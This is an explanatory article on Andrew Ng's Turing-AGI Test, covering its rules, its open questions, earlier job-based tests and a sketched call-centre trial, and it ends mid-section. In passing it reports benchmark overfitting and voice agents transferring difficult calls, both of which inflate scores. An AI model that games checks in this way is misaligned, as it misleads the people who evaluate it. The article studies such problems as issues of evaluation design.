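# Andrew Ng's "Turing-AGI Test": judging artificial general intelligence by job performance

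## What Andrew Ng proposed

Andrew Ng, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and entrepreneur, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in January 2026 as a way to decide whether an AI system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Roughly like a new remote employee, the system gets a computer with an internet connection and some training for a job it did not know about beforehand, then works for several days. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

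Ng proposed the test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter to readers of the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, the online-teaching company he founded. The letter opened issue 334 of The Batch (2026), dated 2 January, and Ng repeated the proposal on the social network X on 6 January, according to Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Proposes Turing-AGI Test in 2026* (2026). The letter describes the kind of trial Ng wants in fewer than a thousand words, and leaves many decisions to anyone who tries to run one.

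### Some background

Ng has spent his career building AI, though he now complains about the publicity around it. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and has also led Stanford University's AI laboratory, according to Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). He co-founded the online-course company Coursera, which has since invested $100 million in his newest venture, a tutoring start-up, according to LearnVector's *A new AI company from Andrew Ng*. In 2024 he popularised the phrase "agentic AI". Any system that took Ng's test would have to be an agent, meaning an AI model that acts in steps: it uses a piece of software, reads the result and decides what to do next.

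Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term AGI began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Ng defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026), he gave the examples of spending five years on a PhD thesis and learning in minutes to drive a truck through a jungle. The thesis takes stamina and originality, while learning to drive the truck takes an ability most adults have without noticing it, to pick up a new skill with hardly any practice.

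In the letter, Ng also says he believes the public takes AGI to mean that computers will be as intelligent as people and able to do most or all knowledge work, though he cites no survey. His test follows this meaning, which is narrower than his own definition because it excludes work such as driving a truck.

The "Turing" in the test's name refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 suggested replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell. AI developers today rely far more on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, usually fixed in advance, used to score and compare systems. Ng wants to keep a judge who is free to ask anything, but without requiring the machine to pass as human or limiting the test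 to fixed questions.

### How the test would work

Ng's example is a call centre, and the rules are easiest to follow through it.

In Ng's proposal, the "test subject" can be either a computer or a skilled professional human. Both receive the same training, so the human is also new to this call centre and has to learn its products and procedures. A veteran with ten years at the same desk would set a much higher standard than anyone expects of a new hire.

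The subject works through a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a web browser and the video-calling program Zoom. Ng compares the subject to a remote worker whose computer works fully except that it has no webcam. These limits matter little for the call-centre job, because the subject has to hear callers, speak to them and look things up, but doesn't need to be seen. However, they exclude every job that needs hands or a body, along with most of what people learn by watching someone in the same room.

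Ng's judge designs a "multi-day experience", which involves picking the job, preparing the training and supplying the work, whereas Turing's judge only asks questions. The judge may choose any experience and does not reveal the choice in advance to the AI or human subjects. A developer who guessed that the job would be in a call centre and spent three months preparing for refund disputes might find that it was checking invoices.

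The subject then goes through training and does the work, with feedback throughout. Ng gives no detail here, but the subject might, for example, spend the first day learning the company's refund policy and start taking calls on the second. After a few calls, a supervisor might point out that it promised a refund to a customer who was outside the time limit. It then matters whether the subject makes the same mistake later in the week.

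This part of the design tests a weakness Ng had described seven weeks earlier. In his letter of 12 November 2025 in The Batch, he wrote that developers have only a few, inefficient tools for getting AI systems to learn from feedback and from repeated exposure to one task, and that the systems handle text much better than other kinds of material. His example of a job that consists of speaking on the phone and improving under correction is therefore close to the worst case for AI as he saw it at the end of 2025, though he may not have chosen it for that reason.

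The computer passes if it can carry out the work task "as well as a skilled human". It does not have to be better or cheaper than the human, or work in the same way. For example, a computer answering calls may take advantage of never tiring and of being able to read the whole policy manual between two calls.

### Ng's reasons

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng writes that AGI has become a term of hype. He argues that businesses which say they might reach it within a few quarters usually justify this by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind, so people conclude that AI is more powerful than it is. He says he has seen this mislead high-school students, who avoid whole fields of study because they think AGI will make them pointless, and chief executives, who plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in a year or two.

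Ng's evidence for the harm is what people have told him. The clearest case, in the November letter, is an email from an 18-year-old about to start college who feared that by the time he graduated, AI would have left him no meaningful work and he would live on a universal basic income. His email shows that the effect exists, but it is little evidence of how common it is.

Ng has also named a motive for setting the bar low. In an August 2026 interview summarised by the newsletter The AI Corner (2026), he recalled that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once had a financial arrangement with Microsoft that depended on declaring AGI. The companies have since renegotiated the deal, and Ng accepts that this incentive is gone, according to a second summary, The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). His broader point, that a company using a loose enough definition could say AGI arrived decades ago, still holds.

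Ng's second complaint is that Turing's test rewards the wrong skill. He points to the Loebner Prize, a competition that staged the test, where imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did. Developers mostly want systems that do economically useful work, so Ng would rather measure that work. An AI call-centre operator, for example, needs to solve callers' problems, and faking typing errors wouldn't help it do that.

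The third concerns benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (an American school mathematics contest) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Their questions are fixed in advance and published, so development teams end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. Any fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can design any experience and keep it secret prevents such tuning.

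In a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum called *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a reader objected that a system might pass by recombining patterns from its training data, without learning on the job. To give the trial a structure that anyone can evaluate, the judge must use familiar tools and routines, and a model's training data is full of these. Even an invented call centre would have screens and scripts much like those of existing ones. The reader grants that a system that passed this way would still be very valuable. I think the objection is weaker than it seems, because experienced human operators also rely on what they learned in earlier call centres, and nobody holds that against them. Ng asks only that the judge keep the task secret, not that the task be unlike anything that existed before.

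Secrecy does less to address the other half of the complaint, narrowness, since a week in one call centre also covers only a small range of work. The test is broad, if at all, because developers cannot know which job is coming and so have to prepare for all of them.

The proposal stems from Ng's fear that unrealistic hype could inflate an investment bubble and lead to another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up, as they did after past disappointments. He does not think the whole industry is overvalued. In another letter, *Understanding the AI Bubble*, he argues that investors put too little into applications, and that if there is a bubble, it may be in the infrastructure for training models. Ng writes that it "will be a good thing" if every contestant fails the test, because that would defuse the hype and make continued investment more reliable.

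He would also welcome a pass. The test would give companies a clear target, and the winner would have built something "incredibly valuable" and earned the right to claim AGI. In an earlier letter, *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng warned that scientific definitions of ambiguous terms such as consciousness can spur progress but also mislead the public. A company that passed his test on one job could likewise advertise the result as AGI in the full popular sense, and the letter proposing the test contains no safeguard against that.

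### What the rules leave open

Anyone running the call-centre trial would have to settle at least the following questions, on which Ng gives little or no guidance.

- How many judges there are. Ng writes of "the judge", so one person's choice of job could decide the outcome.
- How many jobs a system must do. The pass rule has "the work task" in the singular. Read literally, one good week on the phones would amount to AGI, which can hardly be what Ng intends.
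- How many humans take the test, and what "skilled" means. Call-centre operators differ a great deal from one another. It is also unclear whether the human should be a skilled operator or a capable professional from some other field, who would be learning the trade from nothing.
- How to score the work. The judge could count solved problems, time calls or ask the callers, and these can disagree. A fast operator may leave people angry. Nor does Ng say how much one disastrous call should weigh against a hundred good ones.
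- Whether the judge knows which subject is the machine. The missing webcam and the phrase "either a computer or a skilled professional human" suggest a hidden identity, but Ng never requires it. A judge who knows may mark more harshly, or more kindly.
- How much developers may customise the system. Secrecy stops them from preparing for the particular job. It does not stop an engineer from stepping in once the training starts, to rewrite the instructions or connect the phone system. Developers call the software around a model, which gives it tools, memory and instructions, a scaffold. If they may rebuild it during the week, the trial measures the engineers along with the model.
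- What the system may spend. A human operator costs a wage. Ng sets no limit on money or computing power.

Whether the test allows customisation matters most to Ng's argument. In the November letter, he reports that one of his teams has a decent AI screener for job applications, and that it took a lot of customisation to build. He takes that effort as evidence that today's AI is not general. A trial that let developers put in the same effort behind the scenes would hide that lack of generality.

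### Ng's position before and since

The test grew out of Ng's existing scepticism about near-term AGI. Late in 2025 he told NBC News that AI is "amazing" and "also highly limited", and he regarded AGI as a distant possibility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'*. In his November letter in The Batch, he wrote that AI that can do any intellectual task a human can is "decades away or longer", and that he would not trust a leading language model, by itself, to prioritise his calendar, screen job applications or choose his lunch.

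Cát Tiên's article *Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI test to redefine AGI* covered the January proposal alongside a public dispute between the researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general or specialised. Ng's test does not depend on the answer, because an AI only has to match a human worker, however general human intelligence may be.

At the end of February, Ng gave Fast Company the same definition and much the same forecast. He said AI was closer than before to matching human intelligence but still "many decades away", as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). According to The AI Corner, in the August interview he still expected it to take decades to work through the list of things AI cannot do. He also estimated that AI could do 30 to 40% of many jobs, drawing on work by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson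 and Andrew McAfee. If that is right, an AI system in the call-centre trial would fail on the rest of the job, and a test of whole jobs is well suited to showing that failure.

Ng's forecast of "decades" uses his broad definition of AGI, which includes writing a thesis and driving a truck. His test can't cover either task, because truck driving can't be tested over Zoom and a thesis takes longer than a few days. A system could therefore pass the Turing-AGI Test long before it met his definition. The forecast doesn't predict when a system will first pass the test, and Ng does not seem to have published a prediction that does.

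In September 2026, two technology executives made the kind of claim the test was meant for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Ng's best-known remarks that month were about warnings of human extinction from AI. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry stoked them for publicity and to shape regulation. His test reflects the same suspicion that companies exaggerate what AI can do because they benefit from it. Constantin's outlet had found that people in the latest wave of warnings were imitating one another, and it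 found no coordinated campaign.

Ng said at a conference in New Delhi in October that AI systems cannot yet eliminate the vast majority of jobs (IANS, *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has run the Turing-AGI Test or announced a competition, and Ng does not appear to have mentioned it by name since January. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, checked the September claims against tests that researchers have proposed over the years and found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

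## Does doing a job show general intelligence?

Ng defends his test partly by appealing to common sense. He argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that if computers are as intelligent as people, they should be able to work as well as a person one might hire. If he is right, a system that fails at the work is not AGI. He also needs to show that a system that passes is AGI, since a pass is the result a company would publicize, but that doesn't follow from his argument.

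Getting from a pass to AGI takes a longer argument, most of which Ng leaves to the reader:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to learn unfamiliar work about as well as a capable person can.
2. The judge may choose any work that a person can do through a computer, and the system's developers do not learn the choice until the test begins.
3. Developers who do not know the choice cannot prepare the system for that job in particular.
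4. Therefore a system that matches a skilled human must have learned the job during the test, or must already have had abilities broad enough to include it. Either would be a mark of general intelligence.

### Why the choice has to be free and secret

Passing the test is evidence of general intelligence mainly because the judge chooses the job freely and in secret. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why with a story about a school inspector. The pupils talk well about the French Revolution, answer questions on prime numbers and play Mozart passably. Then the inspector learns that the principal had guessed the questions, and that the school had taught nothing else for three years. The inspector can no longer infer anything from the pupils' good answers about their education as a whole. Similarly, a developer who knew the job in advance could prepare an AI for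 that job alone.

Some measurements support the worry. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark related to SWE-bench, one of those Ng complains about. Its makers hold some tasks back from developers and run the models in a standard scaffold. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), leading agents scored at least fifteen points lower on it when it came out, and the gap has persisted. The figure does not separate the effects of secrecy, the standard scaffold and any difference in task difficulty.

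Keeping the tasks secret would achieve little if the judge had only a short list to choose from. A commenter under the LessWrong post credits Turing with removing both the syllabus and the pass mark. Developers can't prepare a system for a set list of questions, and they can't complain that the questions were too hard when a human is answering the same ones. Ng also omits both from his test of work. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1637, when Descartes argued that a machine might equal people at particular things but could not act "in all the contingencies of life" as reason allows people to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses this passage as a possible forerunner of Turing.

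A judge who tests an agent on some work must infer how well it would do the other work the judge could have chosen. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) analyzes the same inference for conversation. If an agent can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible conversations and a judge draws conversations at random, the chance that the agent does well in at least three quarters of them falls exponentially as the number of draws grows. At 1,000 draws it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. With a single draw, however, an agent that can manage just under half of all conversations will pass almost half the time.

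A trial with one job has a sample size of one, and the sample isn't random, because the judge picks whatever job comes to mind. A pass shows that the system can do one job its developers had no particular reason to expect, which isn't enough to conclude that it has general intelligence. The trial's designers would need statistics to decide how many jobs are enough.

The training period also lets the judge tell someone who can't do the job from someone who hasn't heard the rules. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) study a version of Turing's game in which one AI agent imitates another, and they prove that an imitator can fail because it lacks a single fact. In their example, the agent being imitated always asks for a password. An imitator that has never met this agent fails, but it passes perfectly if it can question a copy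 of the agent beforehand. A new call centre worker likewise needs to be told facts such as the refund limit and the name of the supervisor who can waive it.

The same researchers had nine language models play the game against one another. The scores sorted the models into much the same tiers as standard benchmarks do, although nobody had written any questions in advance. So a test that the examiner makes up on the spot can measure something real, at least in conversation.

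### Earlier tests based on jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace Turing's. In the passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he says AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. To colleagues who might think this too hard, he replied, "After all, humans do all of those things." In a 2008 Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson showed a sample of 22 jobs from an American list of more than 1,500. The sample included paralegals, proofreaders, dishwashers and a roofer's helper.

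Nilsson later relaxed the rule. Many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did, so he was content to check that machines could automate a job, even if nobody had used them for it. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests going further and giving the machine a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list. A published list of exams would be the sort of curriculum that Ng wants to avoid. Ernest Davis raises another problem in a chapter for the OECD. He points out that people developed exams to tell humans apart, and that the results can mislead when the candidate is an AI system.

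A developer could also raise Nilsson's fraction by bundling hundreds of special-purpose programs. MIRI calls such a bundle a "Kludge AI" and says it would not have general intelligence, since it might be unable to apply what it had learned in one field to another. Nilsson did not want such a bundle either. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his call for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of thousands of jobs. But his test measures only how many jobs a machine can do, not how it came to do them.

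Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replaced the list with one assignment. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, while a human could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign contracts. Suleyman wants to know what the machine can do, not whether it is intelligent "as such". He calls a system that passes "artificial capable intelligence", which he places short of AGI. In July 2023 he thought such a system could be as little as two years away.

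A bank balance is easy to read, but it depends on luck and the market as well as ability. Developers also know the assignment, so they can build a system for it alone. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried something similar on a very small scale. It let Claude run a vending business in its office under the name Claudius, and concluded that it "would not hire Claudius."

Steve Newman's reasoning is the closest to Ng's. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 essay, he defines human-level performance at a task as the level at which people would no longer be paid to do it. Counting lost jobs would show this too late, because employers are slow to change and the law sometimes requires a licensed person. He therefore proposes trial projects that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer.

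In rejecting job interviews, Newman quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that people are good at guessing from one strong performance what else a person can do. The same guess goes badly wrong with an AI program, whose competence may be far narrower than any human's. This problem also counts against trying only one job, because a week of good work on the phones is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a new colleague's.

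Newman says he can't see how to design a self-contained project for work that involves a lot of contact with customers or colleagues. Ng's call-centre example is this kind of work, but his test avoids the problem by having the subject do the job itself. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a later reason to prefer whole jobs: AI models matched industry experts on GDPval, a costly benchmark of realistic work tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained limited.

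Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" in a July 2025 interview (transcript in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025), though he said he had not come up with it. An employer contracts an agent for one to three months. The agent passes the test for that role if the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine. Mann would repeat this over a basket of jobs, much as statisticians price a basket of goods to measure inflation. If machines passed for about half of all jobs, weighted by money, he would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, had arrived.

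In Mann's version, the employer must not suspect anything, so the machine has to pass as human for months. Ng's version can avoid this drawback. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, criticises Turing's test for also requiring a machine to pass as human, which discourages it from showing abilities that people lack, such as very fast arithmetic.

| Test | The work | Does the developer know it in advance? | Standard for a pass |
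| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs people do for pay, including physical ones | Yes | Acceptable work; the score is the fraction of jobs |
| Suleyman, 2023 | Turning $100,000 into $1 million online | Yes | The money |
| Newman, 2023 | Trial projects of hours, days or longer | Not specified | A person who usually does that task |
| Mann, 2025 | A contract of one to three months, repeated across jobs | Not specified | The employer chooses to hire it |
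| Ng, 2026 | Any work done through a computer, with training, over several days | No | A skilled human given the same experience |

Ng adds the secret choice of job, the training inside the test and the person who goes through the same experience. None of these was new in 2026, and the LessWrong post had already recommended keeping tests varied and secret, but none of the four earlier proposals combines all three. Ng leaves out breadth. His pass rule, read literally, requires only one job, whereas Nilsson counts jobs and Mann weighs them. A test that counted jobs as theirs do and kept the choice of jobs secret as his does would be better than any of the five proposals.

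### Two systems in one call centre

Suppose two systems take Ng's test. The first is a specialist that engineers have spent a year customising for call centres. They have connected it to the phone software, written its refund procedures and tuned it on thousands of recorded calls. It does no other job well. The second is a generalist, a model with ordinary office tools and no special preparation. It can match a skilled human in eighteen of the twenty occupations the judge might choose.

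If the organisers announce in advance that the job will be in a call centre, both systems pass. The specialist may well score higher, in which case ranking by score would put the narrower system first.

If the judge instead draws one of the twenty occupations at random and in secret, the specialist passes one time in twenty and the generalist eighteen times in twenty. The generalist is then eighteen times as likely to pass, so a pass is fairly good evidence of generality if these are the only two entrants. But Ng has in mind a competition, which attracts more than two. If twenty companies each enter a specialist for a different occupation, one of them will be ready for whichever job is drawn. Its owner will claim AGI, and the secret draw will only have determined which company makes the claim.

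A second job would show which system is a generalist and which is a specialist. Suppose that on the fourth day the judge moves both systems from answering phones to checking invoices. The generalist can read the manual and start, while the specialist needs its engineers again. Adams and colleagues used nearly the same example in 2012, when they wrote about Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Moving its technology to call-centre support would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. Their first requirement for AGI is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent, although the agent may change itself freely.

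That rule would also settle how much customisation Ng's trial should allow. An employer might be happy with a specialised system that its engineers rebuilt overnight to check invoices, but passing that way would show little about how general the system is. Because Ng published his call-centre example, it is now the easiest job to guess, so a judge who wants the job to be a surprise should choose a different one.

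### Objections to reading a pass as intelligence

A machine might do all this by rote. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the classic version of this objection. Block, a philosopher, imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn of an hour's conversation. It would pass Turing's test while having, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster". Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible but calculates that nobody could build one. The number of possible conversations grows so quickly with their length that less than a minute of talk would exhaust a memory the size of the universe, so no machine could get through several days of phone calls this way.

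This rules out pure memorisation, but not a large bundle of narrow skills. Ng judges the work and ignores the method. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also treats what a system can do as more important than how it does it, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Ignoring the method is reasonable if the judge can invent jobs. A bundle of skills that covered every occupation on a published list could still fail at an unlisted one. If it kept succeeding at unlisted jobs, it would be hard to say what generality it lacked.

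Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the DeepMind scheme for sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between, and proposed five levels. Adding more jobs to Ng's test would help with this, but if each job brings in a different skilled professional, the machine has to equal all of them, which no person could do. MIRI concedes that its list of exams would be "unfair" in this way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) avoids the problem by requiring abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and explicitly not everyone's combined expertise. The equivalent in Ng's test would be to compare the machine with a capable professional who is new to the job and learns it in the same week.

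### What a failure would mean

AI systems have uneven abilities, so one could be brilliant at science and still fail at routine office work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes the "jagged" profile that one group of researchers found when they applied a battery of psychological measures. The systems were strong on tasks that draw on dense knowledge and critically weak at storing long-term memories. A system like that might solve a hard chemistry problem but forget within days how its supervisor wants invoices filed.

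Under Ng's definition, the system should fail, because excellence in chemistry does not make up for being unable to file invoices. A human chemist with no talent for office work could still learn to file them within the week. But a pass-or-fail test gives a system that excels at chemistry the same mark as a chatbot that can do neither job. Ng hopes that a round of failures would defuse hype, but newspaper readers could easily and wrongly conclude that the systems are weak in general. Publishing results for each job, with the reason for each failure, would make this less likely.

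### Familiar patterns, missing bodies and paid work

The objection on DeepLearning.AI's forum, that any job a person can design resembles the training data, is stronger under some definitions of AGI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires a system to solve novel problems "for which it was neither explicitly designed nor trained". Read strictly, that definition would rule out most office work as a test, for people as well as machines. The forum's reader suggests a more modest aim in *The Batch*, to test whether the system can combine familiar concepts in a new setting under time pressure and feedback.

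A judge can do better than that by making the job break the usual pattern. For example, the company might refund late returns in full and prompt ones only in part. Any subject, human or machine, that relies on what call centres normally do will get the first call wrong. The judge can then compare how many corrections each needs before getting it right. Kenneth Forbus, also writing for the OECD, points out that a human assistant can learn a routine office task without hundreds of examples, let alone millions. If the machine and the person each need two corrections, it is hard to see why the machine's training data should disqualify it.

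By limiting the test to remote work, Ng leaves out physical tasks and gives up much of what Nilsson wanted. Perhaps a third of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample could be done from a computer with no webcam. *A Definition of AGI* defends a similar exclusion because it aims to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. That is a fair reason, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that including or excluding the body is a choice about which tasks are valuable. Ng's test makes that choice when it leaves out jobs such as home health aide and dishwasher. A company whose system passed could claim generality in remote work, but it would need other evidence to claim that the system could do "most jobs".

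The last objection is that economic value differs from intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* directs it at OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work" and so treats other work as worth less. The objection applies fully to Suleyman's test, which uses money as the score, though he says he isn't measuring intelligence. It applies less to Ng's test, which doesn't score revenue. He uses jobs because they mix many abilities and because experienced people already know what good work looks like. His judge could also choose unpaid work, such as organising a village fair by phone and email or helping a neighbour contest a parking fine.

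## How the test could be run

Ng's letter only outlines a trial, so organisers would have to decide the details. The design below is one possible version. It follows Ng's outline, but the added rules and all the numbers are assumptions that organisers might reasonably change.

### Drawing the jobs

Ng would let the judge pick any job, but a random draw is safer because neither the company nor a judge with a favourite job can choose. Aguilera Briones points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which the party claiming AGI has chosen. The organisers could start from an official list of occupations, like the American one with more than 1,500 entries that Nilsson sampled. They would remove jobs that need manual work, a licence or months of study, publish the remaining list and draw from it at random.

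The organisers could strike out so many jobs that only easy office work remains, so they should publish the deleted jobs too. Any result would apply only to the jobs left on the list. The organisers would also have to decide whether to give each occupation an equal chance of being drawn or to weight it by the number of people who do it. Weighting by headcount seems closer to what Ng thinks the public means by "most or all knowledge work".

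The judge would still design the week, including any unusual refund rule that stops a subject from relying on habit. Developers would hand over their finished systems before the draw. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a precedent, a trial of the AI sales agent Javo run by the company behind it. The company froze the model on 24 April 2026, a week before the trial began, and removed from its training data every conversation that mentioned any of the 100 participating websites.

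### Who counts as a skilled human

The organisers' choice of human workers for comparison could decide the result. In a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Tannenbaum summarises, chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold loan renewals as effectively as proficient workers and four times as effectively as inexperienced ones.

Job performance depends on familiarity with the workplace as well as skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's maintainers to fix the same issues. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. In Ng's test, the human goes through the same training as the machine, so the contractor is the fairer comparison.

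Many studies have used whoever was easy to recruit as their human baseline. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite 2025 work by Kevin Wei and colleagues on the common faults of human baselines: small or convenience samples, different versions of a test for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, has developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

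For the call centre, the organisers might hire people with at least two years' experience at other companies and none at this one. They could also recruit two groups with different levels of experience, as the company did for one part of Tannenbaum's study. It recruited 12 sellers with one to three years' experience and 12 with five or more, checked their employment, and paid them $32 an hour plus $8 for each sale. Comparing the machine with each group would show whether the verdict depends on which one it has to match.

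The result also depends on whether the organisers compare the machine with the average worker or the best one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models against 24 experts at designing machine-learning experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human standard. That standard suits a study of how AI compares with top researchers, but Ng writes only of "a skilled human" in his letter, so the illustration uses the average of the skilled workers.

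Ng gives the human a web browser, which complicates the comparison because the human can then use any chatbot on the internet. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build software agents for businesses, the human participants could use an AI coding assistant, and the AI system trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), if people may use AI, the human standard rises whenever their tools improve, and in the extreme case people could match any AI by using it.

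For a test of AGI, the organisers should forbid the human workers to use AI assistants and record their screens to check. An employer might care more about a third group, workers with AI assistants. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should mainly evaluate such teams, because testing AI alone against people alone steers developers towards replacing workers. Including this group would add useful information without changing whether an AI passes.

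### Training, tools and money

In the illustration, every subject spends Monday in training and takes 40 calls a day from Tuesday to Friday, 160 in all. People and machines get the same manual, screens and practice calls. Every evening, a supervisor reviews the same number of calls for each subject and sends written corrections.

The length of the trial can change who wins. *K-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study, RE-Bench, in which AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight. That pattern may be out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each attempt up to 120 hours and saw no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would have put the experts ahead. Either way, the organisers should set the length before they see any results.

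After the draw, developers may restart a crashed system but may not rewrite its instructions or build it new connections. The system can freely change its own notes and methods. This is much stricter than commercial practice. On each website, Javo had instructions prepared for that site, access to the catalogue and tools for adding goods to a basket. In the call centre, the machine would have to work out how to use the ordinary screens, as a new employee does.

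Developers need to choose technical settings before the test, since a bad audio connection can make a good system perform badly. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tested voice agents on simulated customer calls, some agents responded to a background broadcast as if the caller had spoken. The researchers had run some of the systems without noise reduction.

The test could limit an AI system's spending to what the human costs. An operator who earns $20 an hour and takes five calls an hour costs $4 a call, while the three best systems in *VAmoS Part Deux* cost about 20 cents. Systems would rarely reach this limit, but it would stop a developer from running a hundred copies on every call and using the best answer.

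### Scoring without knowing who did the work

Neither the supervisors nor the people who mark the calls should know which subjects are machines. In *TasteVal*, a separate AI agent carried out the experiments without being told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Tannenbaum had three trained annotators mark sales conversations without knowing who the seller was. For phone calls, the organisers could give markers transcripts instead of recordings, since a synthetic voice might reveal the machine. The machine's wording might also reveal it, so the markers should guess whether a person or a machine handled each call. If they guess right far more often than chance, their marks deserve less trust.

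The organisers also have to choose the main measure before the first call, because plausible measures can disagree and a company free to choose afterwards would report the most favourable one. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when Alibaba gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant, service got faster and ratings improved, but there was no significant change in how many customers came back with the same problem.

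A call would count as resolved if the subject handled it within the company's rules and the caller did not return with the same problem within three days, the period Ni and colleagues used. The organisers would separately count dangerous errors, such as reading out another customer's address, and set a limit for them in advance.

Handing a call to a colleague counts as a failure unless the manual requires it. Otherwise a subject could improve its score by transferring difficult callers. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents transferred 7.6% of angry calls and 4.1% of calm ones, although they were supposed to resolve all of them. For the same reason, the phone system must assign calls at random. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an AI system at Alibaba that handled only standardised chats the company had classed as suitable for it. Comparing its raw success rate with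 that of staff who handle everything else would overstate its ability.

### Telling the callers

Callers have a stake in the test, since many are ringing about their own money. But telling them they are talking to a machine can change the result. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the chatbot identified itself before the conversation. If only the machine has to identify itself, the test partly measures how people feel about machines.

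Giving every caller the same notice would largely avoid this. Before the phone system assigns a call, a recording tells the caller that either a person or an AI system will answer as part of a study, and offers the normal line instead. Only callers who agree to take part are randomly assigned, so any wariness affects both groups. Callers who ask whether they are speaking to an AI must get a truthful answer, and the organisers should record each time a caller asks.

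The result would then cover only callers willing to take the chance, who may be more patient than other callers. Where the law requires an AI system to identify itself at the start, the organisers could hire actors with prepared problems, who can consent fully but have no real refund at stake. The human operators must also consent, since they are subjects too. Kulveit and colleagues note that getting ethics approval and recruiting people takes far more time and money than running a fixed benchmark.

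### How many calls

Suppose the human operators resolve 80% of calls. The organisers cannot require the machine to score exactly 80%, because even two equally good groups would rarely get identical scores. They also cannot pass the machine just because they find no significant difference, since they would almost never find one in a trial with thirty calls.

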